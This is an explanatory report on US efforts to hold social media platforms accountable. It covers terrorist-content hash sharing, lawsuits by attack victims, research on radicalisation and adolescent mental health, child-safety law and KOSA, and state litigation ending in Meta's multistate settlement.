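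The database was even less useful against the material that had radicalised Gendron. By his own account, he was influenced by a short clip of the Christchurch video that he saw on 4chan, a lightly moderated forum that did not belong to GIFCT. Hashes can catch a file like that clip, but not the racist arguments around it, because people can reword an argument endlessly and most versions are lawful.

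GIFCT cannot force companies to join or members to delete anything. Outsiders cannot easily check its work because a list of hashes is unreadable. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the terrorism research consortium START recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025.

### Why the victims' lawsuits failed

Victims and their families have sued the platforms repeatedly. None of the cases below reached a trial.

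| Case and attack | Latest main ruling | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook*: Hamas attacks in Israel, 2014 to 2016 | Second Circuit, 2019 | Section 230 |
| *Twitter v. Taamneh*: ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub, 2017 | Supreme Court, 2023 | The companies had not knowingly and substantially helped the attack |
| *Gonzalez v. Google*: ISIS attacks in Paris, 2015 | Supreme Court, 2023 | Apparently the same flaw as *Taamneh*; the Court left Section 230 undecided |
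| *M.P. v. Meta*: Charleston church shooting, 2015 | Fourth Circuit, 2025 | Section 230, with causation as a second ground |
| *Patterson v. Meta*: Buffalo, claims against Meta, Google and Reddit | New York Court of Appeals, 2026 | Causation |
| *Patterson v. Meta*: Buffalo, claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan | New York Court of Appeals, 2026 | Section 230, because the complaints did not identify these services' addictive features |

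In *Force v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the families of four Americans whom Hamas had killed, and one survivor, argued that Facebook's algorithms had delivered Hamas's posts to the attackers. Their evidence of a link varied by attack. According to the court, Hamas posts had encouraged people to ram cars into light rail stations before a driver killed a three-month-old baby at one in Jerusalem. The complaint did not identify the posts that had encouraged the attacker who killed Taylor Force, a graduate student.

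The court did not have to decide whether that was enough, because it held that Section 230 barred the federal claims. The majority thought Facebook was still acting as a publisher when it matched posts to users, because its software treated all content alike, "whether it concerns soccer, Picasso or plumbers" (Fortune, 2019). Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed because he thought Facebook went beyond publishing when it suggested friends and groups, which helped to build networks.

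The Supreme Court took up *Gonzalez* to settle the question but did not answer it. In *Taamneh*, decided the same day, the justices held unanimously that aiding and abetting terrorism requires "conscious and culpable participation", in the words of Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. Leaving ISIS accounts up did not meet that standard. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion described recommendation algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure and "agnostic as to the nature of the content", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. The allegations in *Gonzalez* were materially identical, so the Court saw no need to address Section 230. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that both decisions were narrow.

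The platforms won *Taamneh* without relying on Section 230, so that law alone does not explain the lack of accountability here. A company is liable under federal terrorism law only if it knowingly helped, and being careless about who uses its service does not usually count as knowing help.

Later plaintiffs sued under ordinary injury law instead. The daughter of Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Black church in Charleston, argued that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised Roof. Judge Barbara Keenan wrote that her claims had a "fatal flaw" because they challenged how Facebook sorts and distributes other people's posts (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child* (2025)). The Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal in October 2025 (Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*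 (2025)). In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit also relied on Section 230 to reject a suit by Rohingya refugees over posts that had incited violence in Myanmar.

The Buffalo families came closest to holding platforms liable. They conceded that the racist posts were protected speech and that Section 230 covered publishing them, and sued over addictive design instead. A trial judge let the cases go ahead in March 2024, but an appeals court reversed her decision by three votes to two in July 2025. *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the majority's observation that nobody claimed the gunman, Gendron, would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos". This point is hard for the families to answer, because it is difficult to sue over the design alone if the content is what made it deadly.

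New York's highest court upheld the dismissals 4–3 on 23 November 2026. In a six-paragraph unsigned opinion, it avoided Section 230 for Meta, Google and Reddit and held that Gendron's crime was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of their platforms' design. In a footnote, the majority limited the ruling to cases in which the design allegedly harmed the attacker and not the plaintiffs, according to Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*. Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief on Google's side in *Gonzalez*, suspects that the majority added the footnote to win Judge Caitlin Halligan's deciding vote.

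Halligan had "little doubt" that a young user could connect a platform's design to damage to their own mental health, but she worried that liability for any violent act correlated with social media use would be enormous. According to WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026), John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, told the broadcaster BTPM News that on this logic Gendron might have a case over his addiction while the people he killed would not. That result seems perverse, but it follows from injury law, which is generally reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. The three dissenters thought the families had alleged enough to continue and noted that Gendron had called himself an online "addict" in his diary, the Associated Press' *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*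 (2026) reported.

### Do recommendations radicalise people?

Because the cases ended early, no court heard evidence on whether recommendations had changed any of these attackers. Most of the experts GAO interviewed believed that recommendation algorithms can amplify extreme content, but one said people could easily find it without them. Researchers have tested the question on much larger groups.

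*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) tracked the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Viewers of far-right channels were a small, stable share of YouTube news viewers. Many reached the videos by routes other than recommendations, and they also tended to visit far-right websites. The study found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos.

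Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. In 2020 they recorded what 1,181 people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for about 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. These viewers usually subscribed to such channels or followed links from other sites, and they had scored high on racial or gender resentment in earlier surveys. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for extremist videos. But YouTube had changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline material, so the study is weak evidence about earlier years.

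In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz compared 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over about two years with the number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. The link weakened or disappeared during internet or Facebook outages, which makes it harder to attribute to some towns already being more hostile. Their measure of local Facebook use was crude because it relied on where fans of Nutella's German Facebook page lived.

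The German result is consistent with the American ones. The YouTube studies suggest that recommendations seldom lead ordinary viewers to extremist videos. Müller and Schwarz did not test recommendations, and their results fit a different process, in which Facebook helps people who are already hostile to encourage one another and act. A study of average viewers could easily miss this process, because attacks such as burning down a refugee shelter require very few people.

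This kind of evidence would not have helped the Buffalo families much. It can suggest that Facebook use increased the number of attacks across a country, but it cannot show which attacks would not have happened otherwise, and a court has to decide about one attack at a time. A regulator with authority over platform design could act on the overall increase, as safety agencies do with other products, provided it did not single out lawful opinions.

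## Child safety at the federal level

Congress has found it easier to legislate for children than for elections or extremism, but it has done so one harm at a time. The FTC enforces limits on collecting young children's data. The Justice Department prosecutes people who sexually exploit children, and a private nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), receives reports of that exploitation. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public-health spokesman, can publish advice. A 14-year-old who became depressed after months of late nights on Instagram was too old for the data rules and was not the victim of a crime, so no agency had a duty to find out whether the app contributed.

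### Why the line is 13

COPPA requires a website to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. Parents can also see what the site holds about their child and have it deleted. The 1998 bill originally gave some protection up to age 16. Online businesses objected, and so did civil-liberties groups, which feared that teenagers would lose private access to information about birth control. Ed Markey, who sponsored the law in the House, later said he had thought 13 was too young but could not get a higher age limit.

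The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to sites directed to children whether or not they know their visitors' ages, but it applies to general-audience sites only if they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting information from a child under 13. Facebook and Instagram considered themselves general-audience services.

If an 11-year-old gives her true date of birth when she opens an account, the platform has actual knowledge of her age and must get her parents' consent or turn her away. If she lies or the platform never asks, it usually has no such knowledge. Checking ages more carefully would have brought a platform mostly legal risk, since the FTC could seek a penalty for each child the platform knowingly kept without consent. Instagram opened in 2010 and did not start asking new users for their date of birth until December 2019. In a 2021 survey by Common Sense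 Media, a children's advocacy group, 38% of children aged 8 to 12 said they had used social media.

The FTC did better when it could show that part of a service was aimed at children. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and New York's attorney general. YouTube had called itself a general-audience site while telling the toy maker Mattel that it beat the top television channels at reaching children aged 6 to 11.

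The actual-knowledge standard is defensible because a site cannot identify children without also checking adults, and making everyone upload an identity document would conflict with the purpose of a privacy law.

The Federal Trade Commission's revised COPPA rule, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), records that some commenters wanted mixed-audience sites to do more than take a visitor's word for her age. The commission declined because it lacked enough evidence to weigh the benefits and burdens. It did extend the rule to biometric data and government identifiers, and it now requires separate parental consent before a site gives a child's data to others for targeted advertising. The commission could not raise the age line or drop the actual-knowledge standard, because both are in the statute.

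The FTC's revision of its COPPA rule was slow even by the agency's standards. The FTC opened its review in July 2019 and received more than 175,000 comments. It finished the rule four days before Trump's second inauguration, then had to approve it again after he froze new regulations (National Law Review, 2025). Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, called it the first major update since 2013. The Magnuson-Moss procedure does not explain the delay, because COPPA lets the FTC use ordinary rulemaking.

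### Tips, prosecutions and an absent strategy

Federal law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual exploitation to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. One reason is constitutional. If the government ordered a company to search its users' files, a court might treat the company as the government's agent, and defendants could argue that the search required a warrant. Many large platforms search voluntarily, using hash matching like that in the terrorism database.

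NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021, 35% more than the year before, according to GAO's *Online Exploitation of Children* (2022). Companies sent more than 29.1 million of them. NCMEC passes reports to police forces in the United States and 140 other countries and territories. Government contracts and grants supplied about 70% of its funding in 2021, but it cannot require platforms to change anything.

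The number of reports is a poor measure of abuse because it also rises when companies search harder. According to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026), reports linked to generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Only a little over 7,000 of the 2025 reports involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material.

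GAO counted 24 components of seven federal departments that had some part in fighting online exploitation. To improve coordination, Congress had ordered the Justice Department in 2008 to produce a national strategy, update it every two years, and put an official in charge. In 2012 it added that the official must be senior and have experience with exploitation cases.

By December 2022, when GAO reported, the department had published the strategy twice, in 2010 and 2016. The 2016 version fully covered seven of the 19 elements that the law requires and set no measurable targets. GAO listed nine national coordinators since 2010, counting the fourth twice because that person returned on an interim basis. One coordinator lasted two months. All of them were on temporary assignment, and one told GAO that coordinators also had to manage work on other issues, such as human trafficking and civil rights.

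Justice Department officials blamed the delays on the pandemic, competing priorities and a shortage of staff. They said the delays had not harmed investigations, and that federal cases over the production of abuse material had nearly tripled in a decade. Their answer is fair for prosecutions but less convincing for problems that no single prosecution can solve, such as the growth of encrypted messaging since 2016.

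This was the closest thing to a risk owner that Congress created for children online. It had a specific mandate, investigative powers and an official who was meant to be accountable for the strategy. But the department filled that post with people on loan for more than a decade, and GAO had already warned in 2011 that parts of the 2008 law were not being implemented. A legal mandate is evidently not enough unless a department's leaders care about it.

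The department published another strategy in 2023, but GAO found that it did not fully include nine of the 19 elements. The department also missed its own June 2025 deadline for the next one. In June 2026 the Department of Justice's *Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche Appoints National Coordinator for Child Exploitation* announced that Alessandra Serano, an experienced prosecutor, would be the single coordinator for child exploitation and human trafficking and would have 120 days to report on an updated strategy.

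She started while the administration was moving investigators to other work. For part of 2025, most agents at Homeland Security Investigations, which shares this work with the FBI, were assigned to immigration, according to Reuters' *Trump promised a sex-trafficking crackdown. His Justice Department hasn't delivered*. In the first half of 2026, prosecutors charged 73 people with sex trafficking, about 22% fewer than the average for the same months in the previous three years. Child pornography charges fell by only 3%, to 1,230 people. Serano told Reuters that work on existing cases might have kept prosecutors from opening new ones.

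### What Instagram's researchers had found

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left. Haugen also took them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, and argued that Facebook had misled its shareholders. No equivalent agency existed to take a complaint that a platform might be making teenagers ill.

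The documents on Instagram included two studies from late 2019. In the first, researchers interviewed 40 teenagers and surveyed about 2,500 in the United States and Britain. Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, 6% of American users and 13% of British users traced them to Instagram. The second was a survey of about 22,000 users in six countries, and one of its slides read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

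Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already reported problems with body image. For 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than hurt. Facebook also calculated that about 1% of all the teenagers in the first survey had suicidal thoughts they felt had started on Instagram.

These corrections matter, and people's own reports of what caused their distress are weak evidence. But Instagram had many millions of teenage users, so even 1% would be a lot of children. Facebook's executives had also seen the research before the public did. In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg for Facebook's findings on children's mental health, and the company sent a six-page letter that left the studies out.

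The FTC had asked platforms about teenagers in its orders of December 2020, but this was a one-off inquiry, and it did not publish the results until 2024. No agency had a right to see Instagram's research routinely. Drug companies, by contrast, must tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious side effects that patients report, even when it is unclear whether the drug caused them.

Another study became public only in November 2025, when lawyers for school districts suing the platforms described a 2020 project in which Meta and the research firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook. After a week, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. It says the method was flawed because the people who felt better were those who already believed that Facebook was bad for them. That is a reasonable concern about any experiment,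 published or not, in which people know they have quit.

### Facebook's arrival on campus

Researchers outside the companies had to find other ways to separate cause from correlation. Facebook had opened to American colleges one group at a time, starting with Harvard in February 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health*, a 2022 paper by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health. It compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it.

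Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a small shift compared with the usual differences between them. The estimated effect was about 22% as large as that of losing a job. Reports of severe depression rose by about 7% from their earlier levels, and reports of anxiety disorders by about 20%. The effects were larger among students who seemed more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

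This is probably the best causal evidence in the field. A whole campus got Facebook at once, so the estimate includes effects on students' social lives as well as on individual users. But it concerns college students in the mid-2000s, before Facebook had a smartphone app or a ranked feed. The effect on a 13-year-old using Instagram in 2020 could be larger or smaller.

Experiments that paid people to quit social media have found effects of a similar size. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid some of them to leave for four weeks, which improved the leavers' well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. In 2025 another team led by Allcott published mental-health results from the 2020 election experiment. Leaving for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.041 among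 Instagram users. The Instagram gain came mainly from women under 25.

When the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments in 2024, he found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations but could not rule out no effect. Critics objected that he had included very short breaks, when people may miss the apps more than they benefit from leaving. Nearly all of these experiments used adults, so the results may not apply to the children whom Congress wants to protect.

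### Two official readings of the evidence

In May 2023 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned in an advisory that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. He cited a study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media were twice as likely to have symptoms of depression and anxiety. In June 2024 he called for a warning label like the one on cigarettes, but only Congress could require it.

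The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, in December 2023. Their committee concluded that the research did not show social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. It also described real harms to some children and benefits to others, and wanted platforms to give researchers more data.

These statements answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. Murthy asked whether anyone had shown the products to be safe, and the National Academies asked whether anyone had shown them to cause widespread harm. The evidence was too weak to show either. Congress never decided who had the burden of proof for social media, as it has for new drugs, whose makers must show that they are safe and effective before selling them.

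### Haidt's case and his critics

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known argument that social media harms children in *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024. In an annual federal survey, the share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Haidt thinks the main cause was the move from a childhood of outdoor play to one spent on phones, which reduced children's sleep, attention and time with friends. He points out that several other English-speaking countries saw similar rises in the early 2010s, when smartphones and Instagram were spreading.

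Haidt also argues that experiments on individuals miss part of the harm. A girl who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay, but she might benefit if they all left together. He therefore wants rules that apply to whole groups, including no social media before 16 and no phones in schools.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that Haidt had mistaken correlation for cause, because adolescents who are already depressed may use social media more, or differently. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had analyzed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Others suspect that recorded depression rose because doctors began to look for it more often.

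Haidt has decent answers to the last two points. Orben and Przybylski's figure combined social media with television and other uses, and combined boys with girls, among whom the correlation with social media tends to be stronger. More screening can raise the number of diagnoses, but it is a poor explanation for a survey that puts similar questions to teenagers every year. Odgers's objection is harder to dismiss, and researchers have tried to test it by following the same children over time. The newest studies disagree:

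- Jason Nagata and colleagues followed 11,876 American children from age 9 or 10 for three years. They reported in 2025 that when a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise a year later. Rising symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against Odgers's explanation.
- Yunyu Xiao and colleagues, also in 2025, studied 4,285 American adolescents. Those whose use of social media became more compulsive had roughly twice the risk of suicidal behaviour. Total screen time made no clear difference.
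- Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester tracked about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. They found no evidence that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.
- Ben Singh and colleagues analysed data on about 101,000 Australian schoolchildren and reported in January 2026 that moderate users generally had the highest well-being. Very heavy use went with lower well-being, and among older teenagers so did using none at all.

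None of these studies was an experiment, so a troubled home could still explain both heavy use and depression. Haidt nevertheless argued in the *World Happiness Report 2026* that social media harms adolescents on a scale large enough to affect national trends. The evidence makes some harm likely, especially among compulsive users, but does not show that social media caused most of the rise since 2010.

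A trial in Bradford, England, led by Orben and Dan Lewer, should provide a better test of Haidt's argument. It is designed to limit social media use for whole year groups of pupils, so that friends cut back together. An American agency with power over the platforms could have required an experiment like this years ago, or at least obtained data from the experiments companies run on their own users.

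### What Congress has passed

Congress has passed laws on some of the narrower problems. The REPORT Act, signed in May 2024, requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement to NCMEC and raised the penalties for failing to report. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It protects adults as well as children. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalise those that do not. The first conviction under the Act came in April, according to UA.News' *US launches center to combat online fraud and sextortion*.

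The removal rule is close to what Kenneth Zeran wanted from AOL, a duty to act on a complaint and look for copies. It also creates the temptation Daphne Keller described, to delete content before checking whether the complaint is valid, because the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith.

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the much broader Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, four months after Haugen testified before their subcommittee. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026), but the House did not take it up. In June 2026 the House passed its own version 267 to 117 as part of a 14-bill package called the KIDS Act, according to Bernard's *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (2026). The differences below come from the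 Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

| Question | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| What must a platform do? | Keep "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address listed harms | Take reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent and reduce listed harms |
| Which harms? | Severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and alcohol, and financial deception, among others | The same, plus eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and some depression and anxiety linked to it |
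| When does it know a user is a minor? | When it knows or "should have known" | When it has actual knowledge, or the circumstances fairly imply it |
| Which services? | Mainly those for sharing users' posts | Also online games, messaging apps and video streaming |

The second row matters most, because the House version leaves out nearly everything that Haugen's documents and Haidt's book were about. The Senate version's duty of care covers those subjects, which is why Senator Rand Paul objects to it. He argues that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid being sued, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. Markey voted for the bill in committee but worries that officials could use it against gay and transgender young people.

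The Senate sponsors reply that the duty applies to design features, such as autoplay, rather than to posts. That argument works for a feature that keeps a child awake whatever she is watching, but less well for eating disorders, because the harm depends heavily on what the posts contain, as it did in the Buffalo lawsuits.

Both versions would give platforms less reason to avoid asking users' ages, because a platform could no longer escape its duties by ignoring obvious signs that a user is a child. Both state that they do not require age verification, but platforms may adopt it anyway to protect themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) notes that courts have found such checks can burden adults' speech as well as minors'.

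The House version would let the FTC seek penalties for a first violation, which it usually cannot do under Section 5. It would also require platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and send the agency the results. The auditors would assess whether minors were likely to use the service and describe its safeguards and how it handles complaints. These audit requirements would not clearly have obliged Instagram to hand over its 2019 slides.

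The package also contains a version of COPPA 2.0, which would extend COPPA's privacy protections to teenagers. The Senate passed its own version in March 2026, so both chambers have approved the extension but have not agreed on one text.

### KOSA's last weeks in this Congress

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version of KOSA, which had 75 co-sponsors, on 5 August 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that Blackburn called the House bill "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. On 30 September Paul blocked Blumenthal's request to pass the Senate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop.

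Other proposals have complicated the bargaining. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana wants a compromise to include a minimum age for social media. Blackburn has been negotiating with the White House to combine KOSA with federal preemption, according to Brookings, a think tank. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general endorsed the Senate version, which would leave states free to enforce stronger protections. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reported that they told Congress children needed safeguards beyond those in the states' settlement with Meta.

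By the end of November the bill had not reached the Senate floor. Blumenthal hoped to attach it to another measure, and some senators saw the annual defence bill as a possibility, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). If that fails, KOSA will have to start again in committee in January, without Blackburn, who is leaving to become governor of Tennessee. Blumenthal expects the Senate version to do better once Democrats control both chambers.

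## State attorneys general and juries

While Congress debated children's safety online, state attorneys general were preparing to sue. They are their states' chief legal officers and can take companies to court under state consumer-protection law. In 2021 nearly all of them joined an investigation into whether social media companies had promoted their platforms to children despite known harms, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. Five years later Meta agreed to set time limits for teenagers and check users' ages, neither of which any federal agency had ever required it to do.

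### How the claims got past Section 230

If Meta told parents that Instagram was safe while its research suggested otherwise, a deception claim would concern Meta's own misleading statement, and Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides. A state suing over deception also generally does not have to prove that any particular child fell ill.

Product-design claims are harder to separate from users' posts. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, ruled that Section 230 barred the states from challenging infinite scrolling and the display of likes in their case against Meta, according to Forsal's *Meta świadomie uzależniła dzieci od platform społecznościowych?*, a Polish report based on Bloomberg's coverage. But she let them challenge filters that alter a person's appearance, and Meta's alleged failure to warn users about known risks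 of addiction, a warning it could have given without checking or removing any posts.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles a parallel group of cases in California's state courts, let a jury hear a broader challenge to platform design. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on infinite scroll and autoplay to get around Section 230, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A feature that the states could not challenge in federal court in Oakland became central to a state trial in Los Angeles. Both courts applied the same federal law, but a state judge does not have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of it.

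### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified only as K.G.M., or Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before trial for undisclosed sums, AP (2026) reported.

Her lawyers had to prove that the companies were negligent and that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

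Kaley testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers argued that features such as autoplay led to longer and less intentional use. They also showed jurors internal documents. According to one, a 2018 presentation, Instagram had to attract children before their teens to succeed with teenagers.

Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, accepted that people could use the app too much but said this was different from clinical addiction. YouTube argued that it was a video service, not social media. It also said Kaley had watched Shorts, its feed of brief videos, for only about a minute a day on average.

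Kaley did not have to prove that Instagram alone made her ill. If she had, Meta's point about the therapists would be a good answer. YouTube's figure is weak evidence about her childhood, because Shorts did not exist until she was in her mid-teens.

On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. Meta's $4.2 million share is about what the company earned from advertising every ten minutes that spring. The cases that follow are a larger financial risk, since a thousand verdicts of the same size would cost the companies $6 billion.

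The verdict is weak evidence about teenagers in general, because the jurors had to decide about one person who said she was badly affected. Population studies have mostly found small average effects, and those findings and the verdict could both be right.

Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later. The appeals could test whether Section 230 allows design claims of this kind, a question the Ninth Circuit left undecided in its August ruling on the federal cases.

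### New Mexico's two awards

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta separately over child safety. State investigators had opened accounts that posed as children and recorded the sexual approaches the accounts received. Meta's lawyers said the company disclosed such risks and worked hard to remove harmful material, although some got through.

On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. That amounts to 75,000 violations at the state's maximum of $5,000 each. New Mexico later won a much larger verdict over Cambridge Analytica under the same statute.

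The state also claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community, such as the pollution of a river. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to help clean up the harm. The order on this claim required Meta to pay a further $567 million and adopt safeguards for children. Meta has said it will appeal the jury's verdict.

### Thousands of cases before one judge

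Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal cases as multidistrict litigation, a procedure that gathers similar lawsuits before one judge for pretrial work. More than 3,000 of these cases were pending in August 2026. The plaintiffs include families, local governments and school districts, which say they have had to spend money on students' mental-health and behaviour problems.

Because the cases are gathered together, the companies hand over documents once instead of in hundreds of courts, and a small school district can benefit from evidence it could not have afforded to collect. Lawyers for the districts used this evidence to reveal Meta's unpublished experiment with Nielsen, in which people who left Facebook felt better.

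The judge then holds bellwether trials, test cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. The companies have settled with some school districts, but thousands of suits by individuals and districts were still continuing when the states settled, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

### The states' four days in court

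The states filed their joint complaint against Meta in October 2023, and the trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented consumer-protection claims, while 29 states brought claims under COPPA, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disregarded its verdict.

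Congress gave the FTC power to enforce COPPA and also let state attorneys general sue under it on behalf of their residents. The states must notify the FTC first, as they did here, and the FTC may join the case. If the FTC has already sued a company for the same violation, the states must wait until that case ends. The FTC could therefore have brought the children's-data part of this case itself.

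Two witnesses were central to the states' evidence, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified that internal research found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. Mosseri faced questions about publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that reminds people to stop scrolling. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it.

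The trial was due to last about six weeks. On 26 August, before its fifth day of hearings, the two sides announced that they had settled.

### Up to $17.1 billion

The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Florida and New Mexico did not join. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which is why some reports put the total at $18 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

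PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the settlement's exhibits:

| Payment | Amount | When Meta owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion | From September 2026 to January 2035 |
| Older claims over Cambridge Analytica | $459 million | In any event |
| The states' investigation and legal costs | $75 million | Within 30 days |
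| Ten further instalments | $5.02 billion | Only if rivals accept comparable obligations |

The guaranteed total is about $12.2 billion, and the maximum is about $17.2 billion, slightly more than the $17.1 billion the states announced. A guaranteed instalment of $1.17 billion is less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue, which was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

Meta must pay the extra $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent time limits, and any of them with annual profits above $10 billion also owes the states at least as much as Meta's extra payments. If that never happens, Meta keeps the money. News reports usually described a looser condition, that rivals adopt similar protections.

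The settlement lists permitted uses for the states' money, including crisis lines, after-school programmes and phone-free school zones, but does not require a state to fund any particular one. After the tobacco settlement of 1998, states spent most of the money on things other than preventing smoking, so the list does not guarantee that teenagers will benefit.

### Two hours a day

Under the settlement, a teenager's access to Facebook and Instagram stops by default after two hours a day, counted across both apps and any linked accounts. Only a parent can lift the limit. This addresses the weakness of "Take a Break", which hardly anyone chose to use. The table shows how the terms would change if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopted them.

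| Term | Meta alone | With all three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours in total | One hour on each app, and two hours in total |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the limits last | Five years | Up to the full ten-year term |

The agreement's payments run for ten years, but its time limits and night blocks expire after about five unless the rivals join (last row). The earlier expiry is easy to miss because most summaries describe a ten-year agreement.

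Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two-hour limit. A teenager who has used up the allowance on short clips can therefore still watch a 25-minute video, although Meta may not suggest it. Meta must interrupt teenagers with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use.

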